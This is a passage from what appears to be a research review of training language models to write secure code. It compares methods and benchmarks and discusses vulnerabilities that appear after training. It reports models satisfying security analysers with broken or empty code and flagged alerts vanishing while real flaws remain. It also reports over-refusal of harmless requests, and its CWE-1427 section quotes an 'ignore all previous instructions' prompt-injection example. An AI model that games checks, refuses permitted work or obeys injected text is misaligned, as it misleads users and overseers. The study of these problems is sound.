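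The effect on ordinary programming was mixed. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ's score fell 6.8 points, from 59.4% to 52.6%, while the distilled Qwen 32B gained about 2 points. Wang and colleagues give these as the two extremes, but their full results show a 7-point loss for Qwen 14B. They suggest that further fine-tuning does more harm to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, as QwQ did. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 14B learned through fine-tuning. QwQ's LiveCodeBench score did not fall when it was given the structured prompt without any training.

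The case for training QwQ is stronger on BaxBench. With the structured prompt, the secure-and-correct rate stayed at 18.4%, and the secure share of working programs rose only from 63.6% to 68.1%. SecPI raised the secure-and-correct rate to 22.0% and the secure share to 84.2%. These models wrote so few working servers that Wang and colleagues had to train them on the benchmark's format before measuring security, and most of the programs still failed the functional tests.

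The training seems to teach a way of working more than new facts about security. Training only on KodCode tasks that a filter had judged irrelevant to security still raised the share of QwQ's working programs that were secure by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for the security-relevant tasks. Competitive programming problems, which involve no outside libraries, raised it by only 7.5 points. The gains also extended to languages other than Python, and a later section examines whether they extend to weakness classes left out of the training data.

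The choice of teacher also mattered. QwQ's secure-and-correct rate rose 8.6 points when it was trained on its own traces, but did not improve when it was trained on traces from the distilled Qwen 32B.

### Why naming the weakness makes worse training data

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that named the correct weakness class for each task. It worked better than their other prompts when they gave it directly to the untrained QwQ. But when they used it to create the training traces and then removed it, the resulting model wrote much less secure code than one trained with the structured prompt.

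In their example, a model writes a function that updates a Python package. The main risk is command injection, in which a malicious package name makes the computer run an attacker's command. When the prompt names this weakness, the model begins its reasoning trace by noting that the code must avoid it, then goes straight to the defence. Given the structured prompt instead, the model first works out what the function has to do. It reasons that the function must run the installer through a system command that includes the package name, so someone could inject code through the name. It then considers other risks, including failing to verify the package server's identity.

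Once the prompt is removed, the first trace refers to a requirement that the task doesn't contain. A student trained on it has to guess the weakness from the task, because the trace leaves out the intermediate steps. The second trace includes them. A prompt that does the analysis for the model helps it produce an answer, but the resulting trace lacks the analysis that the student is supposed to learn.

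### PurpCode

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, so it has to teach the model how to reason as well as what to reason about. It also trains the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The approach adapts OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written safety rules and practises applying them.

In the first stage, rule learning, the model answers each request eight times. Its input includes general safety guidelines and hints about the relevant weaknesses. For a request to load a YAML file, for instance, the model should reason that unchecked input is risky and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. If any answers pass automatic checks, the model trains on one of them. The input used for training leaves out the specific hints but keeps a short reminder of the guidelines.

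These hints name the weakness, which SecPI's experiment gives reason to avoid. However, PurpCode discards answers that fail its checks and doesn't rely on the traces alone. Its second stage uses GRPO on a mixture that includes 78,000 code-security requests, 46,000 ordinary coding tasks and 11,000 security questions. For a code-security request, the reward is 1 if the answer contains code and Amazon's analyser CodeGuru finds no serious problem in it, 0.8 if the model refuses, and 0 if the code is insecure.

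Liu and colleagues added the lower reward for refusals after the model learned that an answer without code always counts as secure. The effect of the 0.2 reduction depends on the other answers in the group. If one of four answers is secure, one is a refusal and two are insecure, the GRPO formula gives the refusal an advantage of 0.77, so training encourages it. If the other three answers are all secure, the refusal's advantage is −1.73, so training discourages it. The model can therefore start by refusing requests it would handle badly and learn to answer them as its code improves.

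The results after each stage fit this pattern. The fourth row covers harmless requests that sound like preparations for an attack.

| Test | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| CodeLMSec, secure | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| CWEval (Python), secure and correct | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% |
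| HumanEval+, solved | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% |

Rule learning made the model refuse far more harmless requests, but reinforcement learning brought refusals below where they had been before rule learning. The final security rates on CyberSecEval and CodeLMSec were well above those of Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the leading models in the comparison, both now long superseded. But CodeGuru, the analyser that supplied the reward, also graded CyberSecEval. On CWEval, which also requires the code to work, the gain was only 8 points. The CWEval scores look like multiples of 4%, so the gain is probably two tasks out of 25. It may be small because the reward for security tasks never checked whether the program worked; only the separate coding tasks had functional tests.

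PurpCode also did well against people trying to break it. Its developers won the defending track of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest among ten university teams, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025). Rival teams had up to five turns per conversation to try to make the defenders' models write vulnerable code or assist an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reports that the winning entry used a custom Amazon model with eight billion parameters, so the win is not direct evidence about the 32B model in the table. Liu and colleagues later replayed 1,000 of the conversations that had targeted their smaller model. The 32B version gave secure answers in 77.6% of them, compared with 45.8% for the original Qwen model and 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

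### SecPI compared with PurpCode

Wang and colleagues tested PurpCode-32B alongside their own models.

| Model | CWEval, secure and correct | CWEval, secure share of working programs | BaxBench, secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode-32B | 30.9% | 64.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 32B (distilled) with SecPI | 54.1% | 85.2% | 17.3% |
| QwQ 32B with SecPI | 62.2% | 87.5% | 22.0% |

SecPI scored far higher than PurpCode on CWEval and used 1,327 examples where PurpCode used tens of thousands, but much of the gap in scores comes from the starting models. Before any security training, QwQ and the distilled Qwen 32B scored 48.2% and 46.9%, at least 16 points above PurpCode after its training. All three belong to the Qwen family, but only PurpCode started from a model without reasoning training. On BaxBench, PurpCode did slightly better than the distilled Qwen with SecPI.

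The test conditions also differed from those PurpCode was built for. Liu and colleagues trained and evaluated it with safety guidelines in the input, while Wang and colleagues tested it with a prompt that had no security instruction. That is a reasonable way to test a model's default behavior, which SecPI is meant to improve, but it may understate PurpCode's performance in its intended setting. Wang and colleagues also did not train the same base model with both methods, so their comparison can't show how much of SecPI's lead comes from the method.

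## Whether the gains survive stricter tests

Many of the gains described so far are in the security rate, which counts a program as secure whether or not it works. A model can raise that rate by writing code that does nothing. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from SVEN, the method that attaches a trained prefix to a frozen model. The task was to write a web function that checks whether a site responds by running the system command `ping`. The danger is command injection, because a visitor supplies the address. With SVEN's secure prefix, the model wrote only a few comments about the command's arguments, and the program counted as secure because comments contain nothing to attack.

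### Three ways to count the same programs

Suppose a model writes 100 programs before security training and 100 after it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 45 | 40 |
| Working but insecure | 25 | 10 |
| Broken, with no security flaw | 15 | 45 |
| Broken and insecure | 15 | 5 |
| **Security rate** | 60% | 85% |
| **Secure share of working programs** | 64% | 80% |
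| **Secure-and-correct rate** | 45% | 40% |

The security rate adds the first and third rows, so it rises by 25 points, mostly because the model now writes many more broken programs. The secure-and-correct rate counts only the first row, and it falls, so a single request is less likely to produce a usable program than before. The secure share of working programs doesn't show this decline either, because it excludes broken programs.

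Fu and colleagues introduced a version of the secure-and-correct rate for several attempts. If s of n programs are both working and secure, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs is usable is

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With one attempt this is simply s / n. Unlike SVEN's security rate, it keeps duplicates.

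The secure-and-correct rate also has a weakness, because a program that crashes lowers it as much as one with a security hole. A developer usually notices a crash but may never notice a security hole, so programs that work but are insecure are the failures most likely to end up in a product. In the example, training reduced the number of these programs from 25 to 10. A fair assessment of a training method needs to include this number as well as the secure-and-correct rate.

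### Tests that check both

To calculate a secure-and-correct rate, researchers need tasks that have functional tests and give the model a chance to make a security mistake. Older benchmarks mostly had one or the other, but the three below have both.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Tasks | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | Short programs in C, C++ and Python | 91, from 34 weakness classes | Two static analysers |
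| CWEval | Single functions in five languages | 119, from 31 weakness classes | Attack inputs run on the code |
| BaxBench | Complete web-server applications | 392 | Exploits against the running server |

Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+ from older security tasks, including those of Pearce and colleagues, and had to rewrite many of them. The original mailing-list task was written for a MySQL server, and its instruction was to "unsubscribe" an address. The new instruction is to delete the address, and the database is stored in an ordinary file, so a test can check the file to see whether the address is gone. The security check still relies on static analysis, and a program passes if neither CodeQL nor Sonar flags it.

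*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the analysers with attacks. Each task has a functional test and a second test that runs the program on hostile input. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that a program fails the second test only if it behaves insecurely, so code that merely resembles a vulnerable pattern passes. However, the attack covers only the weakness that the task is about.

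BaxBench, by Vero and colleagues, is harder because the model has to write an entire application. It combines 28 kinds of application with 14 web frameworks. In early 2025, the best model wrote correct and secure applications for 35% of the tasks. In November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues reported results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the 84 Python tasks that need only one file. Its applications worked for 65.9% of these tasks, and both worked and resisted every exploit for 38.9%. These figures don't show how much the best score has improved, because DeepSeek-V4.1-flash isn't one of the strongest current models and was tested on only part of the benchmark.

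The gap between working and secure code is also large for stronger models. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, but only 24% to 36% also avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests.

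### What remained of SVEN's gain

Fu and colleagues ran CodeGuard+ on the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model from SVEN's original tests, with and without the secure prefix. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Measure | CodeGen | CodeGen with SVEN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.7% | 71.9% | +18.3 points |
| Working programs | 49.9% | 43.0% | −6.9 points |
| Secure-and-correct rate | 26.1% | 29.1% | +3.1 points |
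| Working but insecure | 23.8% | 13.8% | −10.0 points |

He and Vechev had measured an increase in the security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. The increase is smaller here partly because 25 of the 34 weakness classes were absent from SVEN's training data, which a later section discusses. Most of the remaining increase disappears when the programs also have to work. The last row is more favourable to SVEN because working but insecure programs became much rarer, though only some of them became secure and others stopped working.

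The losses were sometimes severe even for classes that SVEN had trained on. CodeGuard+ has 33 tasks from those classes. In 11 of them, SVEN's security rate was at least as high as the original model's but its secure-and-correct rate was lower. The mailing-list task is the worst case. The security rate rose from 95% to 100%, while the secure-and-correct rate fell from 76% to 2%. One of the programs contained this line:

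```python
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

The code passes the address to the database separately from the query, so SQL injection is impossible. But the query doesn't name a table, so it can't find the subscriber or delete anything. SVEN's training marks the tokens that a repair changed, and here the model seems to have learned the form of the repair while getting worse at writing the query around it.

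Changing the sampling method was much simpler than adding the prefix, and it helped more. The results above use nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones. Fu and colleagues also tried beam sampling, which keeps several unfinished programs at once and continues the more promising ones. This raised the original CodeGen's secure-and-correct rate from 26.1% to 33.8% without any training. With beam sampling, SVEN added another 2.5 points.

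Forcing CodeGen to include particular safe elements, such as a bounds check or the name of a safe library function, and to avoid unsafe ones raised its secure-and-correct rate to 51.3%. But someone had to write these constraints for each task, so the method doesn't help a user who doesn't know what the danger is. Applying the same constraints to SVEN gave only 46.3%, probably because fewer of its programs worked to begin with.

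### Code that disappeared

CodeGuard+ is small, and Fu and colleagues tested only one trained method on it. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, used two Python benchmarks with more than 1,100 tasks each. They compared SVEN and SafeCoder with two methods that don't change the weights: Fu and colleagues' constraints, and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until the analyser Bandit finds no vulnerabilities. They applied the methods to five open models and counted a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all found no vulnerabilities in it.

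On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the secure-and-correct rate compared with the original models. Only the constraints raised it, and only for two of the five models. Dai and colleagues had chosen those constraints after seeing which flaws the analysers found in the original model's code. The other benchmark was so hard that even GPT-4o passed all the functional tests for only 8.7% of the tasks, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

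One might object that a program which passes nine of ten tests is still useful. Dai and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that gives partial credit. A program that any analyser flags scores 0, and one that passes a share p of its functional tests scores

(eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1)

The score is 1 if all tests pass and 0.38 if half do. The trained models still mostly scored below the original models, so a few narrowly failed tests cannot explain the losses.

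The researchers then looked at individual tasks that the original DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had solved with working but insecure code. The percentages they report imply that there were 146 of these. With SVEN, the model instead wrote broken programs that no analyser flagged for 69 of the tasks, and with SafeCoder it did so for 20. Manual inspection showed that in 52 of SVEN's 69 cases and 12 of SafeCoder's 20, the vulnerable code was gone and nothing had replaced it. Six more of SVEN's programs were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. In five of SafeCoder's cases, the vulnerability was still there and the analysers had missed it.

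SVEN also broke 59% of the tasks that DeepSeek-Coder had originally solved with working, secure code, and SafeCoder broke 28%. These losses are hard to justify as a trade-off for security, because the analysers had found no flaw in the original programs. SafeCoder's losses may be partly due to applying it to a model that was already instruction-tuned, a problem described in the section on preference training.

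Dai and colleagues also found that CodeQL measured security poorly on these tasks. It passed nearly 100% of the programs from every model, trained or not, which hid any improvement. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, CodeQL gave a security rate of 98.8%, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. To find out which tool was most accurate, the researchers checked 44 sampled programs that Mistral had generated with SVEN by hand. Their published counts cover 42 of these programs, half of which were vulnerable.

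| Checker | Vulnerable programs found, out of 21 | Safe programs wrongly flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The language models instead flagged secure programs as vulnerable. Llama called every program vulnerable, so its results couldn't distinguish secure programs from vulnerable ones. The sample is small and comes from one model and one method, but the original tests of SVEN and SafeCoder also relied mainly on CodeQL.

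Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* how such a miss can happen. A program written with SVEN's prefix loads a login token with Python's `pickle` module. Pickle data can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it, so an attacker who sends a forged token can take over the server. Bandit flagged the program, but CodeQL did not, because the call sits inside a block that catches errors, where CodeQL failed to trace the data back to its source.

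### When every checker has to agree

The lowest figures come from *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026), which uses tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark. According to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, each task comes with a secure solution that passes all of its tests and an insecure one that fails at least one security test. Tessa and colleagues requested ten programs for each of 67 tasks and checked them with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the benchmark's tests. A program counted as secure and functional only if it passed all four checks.

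| Share of the 670 requested programs | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw found by CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| No flaw found by Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Passed the functional and security tests | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| Reported as satisfying all four | 7.0% | 10.2% |

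The paper's text contrasts SafeCoder's 10.2% with 54.6% from CodeQL, but its results table gives 54.6% as Bandit's figure and 64.8% as CodeQL's. More seriously, the table's last row can't be right, because programs that satisfy all four checkers must also pass the tests, yet the row reports more of them than the 5.8% and 3.0% that pass. Its numbers almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts, which suggests that GPT-4o alone determined them. Either way, very few programs were both working and secure, and CodeQL's rate was more than ten times too high for both methods.

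Requiring every checker to agree is very strict, because one false alarm is enough to reject a good program and each additional checker adds more false alarms. If GPT-4o flagged safe programs as often as the Qwen model did in Dai and colleagues' sample, it alone would reject 18 of every 21. The functional tests can also be strict. In one case, PromSec was supposed to write a function that creates an encryption key. It wrote a script that creates a good key but doesn't define the function, so the test failed, even though a programmer could fix the problem in a minute.

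Tessa and colleagues also didn't run this test on the models without security training. CodeLlama-7B, the model underneath SafeCoder, is old and small and might have done just as badly without that training. The study therefore can't show whether the training helped or hurt, though it does show how badly an analyser can overestimate security. Dai and colleagues' comparison with the original models is better evidence of the training's effect. Tessa and colleagues also report that rewording the comments in a prompt made both methods less secure.

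### Satisfying the analyser

An analyser that misses flaws is a bigger problem when the model is also steered to pass its checks. Lunghi and colleagues (November 2026) measured this effect in code generation guided by alerts, scoring the same programs with both the analysers and an independent judge. Their study involved no training, but preference training and reinforcement learning use the same kind of alerts.

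In two of the researchers' methods, Semgrep checks the program after every line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code and the model tries again, with the alert included either in a code comment or in the prompt. In two versions of an older method, FDSP, the model finishes the program and then repairs it using a report from Bandit or Semgrep. In the control, the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser. The table shows results for two models on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks that tend to set off analysers. All figures count only working programs, as a share of all tasks.

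| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: no alerts | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: judged secure | Qwen2.5-72B: no alerts | Qwen2.5-72B: judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.0% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Alert in a comment | 22.4% | 45.7% | 47.9% | 35.2% |
| Alert in the prompt | 57.1% | 64.4% | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Repair from a Bandit report | 53.9% | 66.2% | 47.0% | 30.6% |
| Repair from a Semgrep report | 58.4% | 61.6% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
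| Self-criticism, no analyser | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.7% | 25.6% |

The study mentioned in the section on preference training tested four analyser-guided methods on three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12.3 to 48.4 points. The study's main measure, the share that also satisfied the independent judge, rose significantly in only two, by 11.9 and 13.7 points. The other ten changes on that measure ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 9.1. With 73 tasks, the study could easily have missed a small improvement, but six of the ten were losses for the two Qwen models. The DeepSeek model also gained 11 points from criticising its own code, so much of its improvement didn't require an analyser.

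Part of the difference between the two measures is harmless, because many alerts on RiskyPy are false alarms and removing them doesn't make a program any safer. But some alerts disappeared while a real vulnerability remained. When Lunghi and colleagues put alerts in the prompt, this happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases they tracked. Those figures are upper limits, because the remaining flaw might be unrelated to the alert. Losing the alert for a real flaw is harmful because a later scan is less likely to catch it.

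The independent judge was a language model, which is a reason for caution given Dai and colleagues' results. Lunghi and colleagues compared it with two software engineering experts on 50 programs. The judge agreed with one expert 74% of the time and with the other 72%, while the experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Experts evidently differ about what counts as a vulnerability, which limits how certain any automatic measure can be.

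BaxBench doesn't need such a judge, and the guidance made results worse there. BaxBench applications have to accept connections from outside their container, and Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, but in 79 of 83 cases they followed the advice, and the tests could no longer reach the application. Adding alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's prompt lowered the share of applications that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the secure-and-correct rate from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that exploits broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but an exploit can't break into a server that it can't reach. Even in a test with real attacks, broken code can look more secure unless the test also checks that the code works.

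### Gains from newer methods

SVEN and SafeCoder date from 2023 and 2024, and the criticisms of them don't necessarily apply to later methods. Many developers of newer methods test the same programs for both security and correct function, and they still report gains. DeepGuard raised the secure-and-correct rate of one model by 19 points, Wang and colleagues' SecPI raised four models' rates on CWEval by 7 to 14 points, and SecCoderX gained 2.0 to 3.5 points on a similar measure. These gains are all smaller than the 21 to 30 points that SafeCoder gained in security rate.

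Some of the reduction occurs because a program has to work to count as both secure and correct. If only half of a model's programs work, its secure-and-correct rate can't exceed 50% unless training also makes more of them work, which security training rarely does. The newer methods also start from more capable models, so their gains aren't directly comparable with SVEN's 3 points.

These results are more credible than the early ones because CWEval's attacks are independent of the analysers and reward models used in training. But they still come mostly from the methods' own developers, who choose which benchmarks and settings to report. *Position* adds that benchmarks such as CodeSecEval draw on public sources that may also be in a model's training data, so a good score could partly reflect memorisation. Each CWEval task also checks for one weakness that was already well known when the attack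 was written.

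## How vulnerabilities change after training

The benchmarks in the previous section test for weaknesses that were well known when researchers wrote the tests. A model's weights don't change after training, but developers may use the model for a year or more. In that time, what counts as secure code can change in several ways, each of which requires different knowledge. Someone may find a flaw in existing software, programmers may adopt a new language or framework, or a setting that used to be safe may become too weak. Attackers may also exploit a type of weakness that isn't yet on MITRE's list.

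### A new flaw in existing software

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPatch*, asked GPT-4o to write a function for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The function sets up zram, which stores compressed data in a computer's main memory. If the set-up fails partway, the function has to release a table that it has already created. GPT-4o's code released the table but kept its address. The repair adds the second of these lines:

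```c
vfree(zram->table);    // release the table
zram->table = NULL;    // clear its old address
```

If the kernel later uses the old address, it reads or changes memory that may now belong to something else. This is a use-after-free error. MITRE's *CVE-2025-21671* (2025), published on 31 January 2025, discloses it as a vulnerability with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, more than a year earlier.

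At that time, keeping the old address was probably harmless. The kernel's reset routine stopped early if a device had never been set up properly, so it didn't touch the table. Song (2024), in *zram*, fixed a different bug in December 2024 by making the kernel reset the device fully every time. The patch removed the early stop and made the kernel check whether the table's address was empty. An old address isn't empty, so the kernel could try to release a table that no longer existed. Song added the missing line in January 2025. The CVE record lists no kernel from before the December change as vulnerable.

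To recognise this danger, a model would need information about how another part of the kernel behaves in particular versions. But always clearing an address after releasing the memory would have prevented the flaw without knowing about the CVE. Other disclosed vulnerabilities have no such general defence. If one release of a library is dangerous, for example, the programmer has to know which release to avoid.

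Seo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 75 serious vulnerabilities from late 2024 or 2025, 57 of them in the Linux kernel. GPT-4o reproduced the original flaw for 67 of the 75 (89.3%). The researchers wanted realistic flaws for testing a repair system, which a later section describes, so they derived each prompt from the vulnerable code itself. The 89.3% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4o writes vulnerable code in ordinary use.

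Far too many vulnerabilities are disclosed for anyone to write a training example for each by hand. Seo and colleagues report more than 40,000 in 2024, and 1,148 in the Linux kernel alone in the first two months of 2025. In *Vulnerability Handling of AI-Generated Code*, Kaniewski, Holstein and colleagues (2024) point out that existing training sets cover only some of the reported vulnerabilities, and that a prompt could not hold descriptions of them all.

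### A known weakness in new syntax

A model can understand a weakness class well and still not know how to avoid it in a new language or framework. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, provides a small example. It introduced template strings, or t-strings, which look almost the same as the older f-strings. Here are both in the mailing-list code from the first section:

```python
# Insecure: the f-string makes the address part of the command
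cursor.execute(f"DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '{email}'")

# Secure with Psycopg 3.3: the t-string keeps the address separate
cursor.execute(t"DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = {email}")
```

Python turns the f-string into one piece of text before the database library receives it. With the t-string, the library receives the fixed text and the address separately, so it can treat the address as data. Psycopg, a library for PostgreSQL databases, supports t-strings from version 3.3. SQL injection hasn't changed, but a model now needs information about what the `t` prefix does and which libraries accept t-strings.

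In this case, a model that has never seen a t-string can still write the older secure version, which still works. The risk is greater when the model edits code that already contains t-strings. If it converts one to ordinary text, perhaps to remove an error message, it can reintroduce the vulnerability. An entirely new language may have no familiar secure version, so the model would have to learn from documentation which functions keep data separate from commands. Static analysers also need new rules, so training methods that depend on their alerts can't cover the new code immediately.

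### A standard that moves

SafeCoder's training pair for RSA encryption keys favours 2,048 bits over 1,024, but that preferred length will go out of date. An RSA key depends on a large number that is hard to split into its prime factors, and a longer key uses a larger number.

The warning against 1,024 bits is still correct, and 2,048-bit keys are far harder to break with ordinary computers. A rough formula for the work needed to factor a number N with the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers this large, is

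Work ≈ exp( (64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

By this formula, a 2,048-bit number takes more than a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one.

The main reason to retire 2,048-bit RSA keys is that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, in November 2024. It would discourage 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and prohibit all RSA keys after 2035. Until then, 3,072-bit keys would remain acceptable.

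In the invented example from the section on supervised fine-tuning, training tripled the probability of "2048" and cut the combined probability of answers other than "2048" and "1024" from 0.10 to 0.05. If an organisation then requires 3,072 bits, training has made the model more likely to give an outdated answer and less likely to give the right one. An analyser that still accepts 2,048 bits would count "2048" as secure.

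After 2035, no number in that position would be right, because the program should use a different algorithm. A model chooses the algorithm earlier, when it imports the RSA library. SafeCoder's mask skips that line, so the pair doesn't teach the model whether to use RSA. Teaching it to avoid RSA would take a new pair in which the RSA program is the insecure one.

Copilot's suggestions of MD5, mentioned in the first section, came from old code in its general training data. With RSA, the security training itself would make the model more likely to give outdated answers. To answer correctly, a model needs the current date, the current guidance, and the length of time the key will stay in use. A key for a short test this year has different requirements from one that must protect documents until 2040.

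### A new weakness class

In November 2024, MITRE (2024) added CWE-1427 to its list. This class covers programs that put untrusted text into a prompt for a language model in such a way that the model may follow instructions hidden in the text. Attacks of this kind are known as prompt injection. The example in MITRE's *CWE-1427* is a program that explains the difference between two weakness classes:

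```python
prompt = "Explain the difference between {} and {}".format(arg1, arg2)
```

A user is supposed to enter two identifiers, such as CWE-77 and CWE-78. But someone could add text after the second one telling the language model to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots. The poem would be harmless, but the same trick could be dangerous if the model can run commands or read private files.

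MITRE lists CWE-1427 as a more specific form of command injection. It closely resembles SQL injection, since both let a user's text become part of an instruction. But a database library can send a command and its data separately, while a language model often can't reliably tell a developer's instructions from a user's. MITRE's example fixes the flaw by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, which wouldn't work for a program that summarises emails, because an email can contain any text. A code model would have to treat prompts as possible commands and, in some cases, limit what the model receiving them can access or do. In a second example, MITRE recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt, since a language model may reveal anything in its input.

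Such attacks were known well before the class was listed, and MITRE's entry cites a paper on them from May 2023. An employee of the security company Praetorian submitted the new class in June 2024, and it appeared on the list five months later. According to Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, such additions are more broadly meant to give AI-specific weaknesses standard names and categories. The class is now used to label flaws in real products. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) describes a flaw published in October 2026 that could have let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions, and the agent might then have run commands under other people's names.

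New classes of vulnerability are much rarer than new disclosed vulnerabilities. MITRE's list contained 934 weaknesses in 2023 and 956 after its latest update in October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), that update added 16 weaknesses and retired three, while the previous one, in April, added none. Not all additions are new problems, because MITRE also adds older ones it had not covered. One of the 16 concerns chip designs that behave differently in simulation from the circuit made from them.

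New vulnerability classes are rare, but they cause a particular problem for security training because even synthetic examples can't be generated until somebody knows the class exists. SafeCoder's dataset is older than CWE-1427 and has no examples of it. To cover this class, ProSec would first need a new analyser rule, and SecCoderX would need new labelled examples.

### Vulnerabilities that were already public

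If outdated knowledge were the whole problem, models would avoid most dangers that were public before their cutoffs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, examined this by studying the versions of software libraries that models choose. They gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. The models came out between April 2025 and March 2026 and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main experiment, the prompt asked for a version number beside each import of an outside library:

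```python
import requests  # version==2.31.0
```

The researchers then looked up the versions in a public vulnerability database. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. When the prompt asked for a separate file listing the libraries, the range was 21.8% to 44.3%, but the models usually left the version numbers out of that file.

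These percentages don't describe everyday programming, because the researchers used only tasks that involved libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and didn't check whether a program used the vulnerable part. When a model gave no version, they assumed the latest one available in February 2026, which was sometimes vulnerable too. This assumption must explain most cases of Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version, because Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoffs of nine of the ten models. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of library uses, so the assumption matters little for it, but 46.2% of its tasks still involved a vulnerable version.

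For each model, 72% to 91% of the different vulnerabilities found this way were public before its knowledge cutoff. Wang, Wu and colleagues obtained six of the ten cutoff dates by asking the models, which is not very reliable, but the lowest figure, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, doesn't depend on one of those six dates. The percentages count each vulnerability once, however many tasks it affects, so they don't show in what share of the vulnerable tasks a well-informed model could have avoided the vulnerability.

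The models also chose versions that were older than their training data, with median release dates 9 to 31 months before the cutoff. More recent training data had not led to more recent choices. Kimi-K2.5 had a cutoff of April 2024, and its median version was from July 2023. Qwen3.5's cutoff was 21 months later, but its median version was from June 2023.

The likely reason is the next-token training described in the first section. A version that has been popular for years appears in many tutorials and project files, while a new release appears in few. Requests, a library for fetching web pages, has more than 50 versions, but 75% of the version numbers the models gave for it were 2.31.0. The warning about a version is usually in a separate security notice, and training on that notice doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to write that version number after an import. Wang, Wu and colleagues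 offer a similar explanation, though they didn't examine the training data directly.

The same preference for old versions also made programs fail for reasons unrelated to security. On another set of tasks, the researchers installed the libraries DeepSeek-V3.2 had chosen and checked its code against them. With Python 3.10, 90.8% of the programs passed, but only 34.2% passed with Python 3.12, which had removed a component that many older libraries need for installation. Python 3.12 came out in October 2023, before the cutoff of every model in the study.

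Wang, Wu and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they told the model to avoid library versions with known vulnerabilities. In the other, they supplied a version of each expected library, using one with no known vulnerability if one existed. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid vulnerable versions | Given suitable versions |
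|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |

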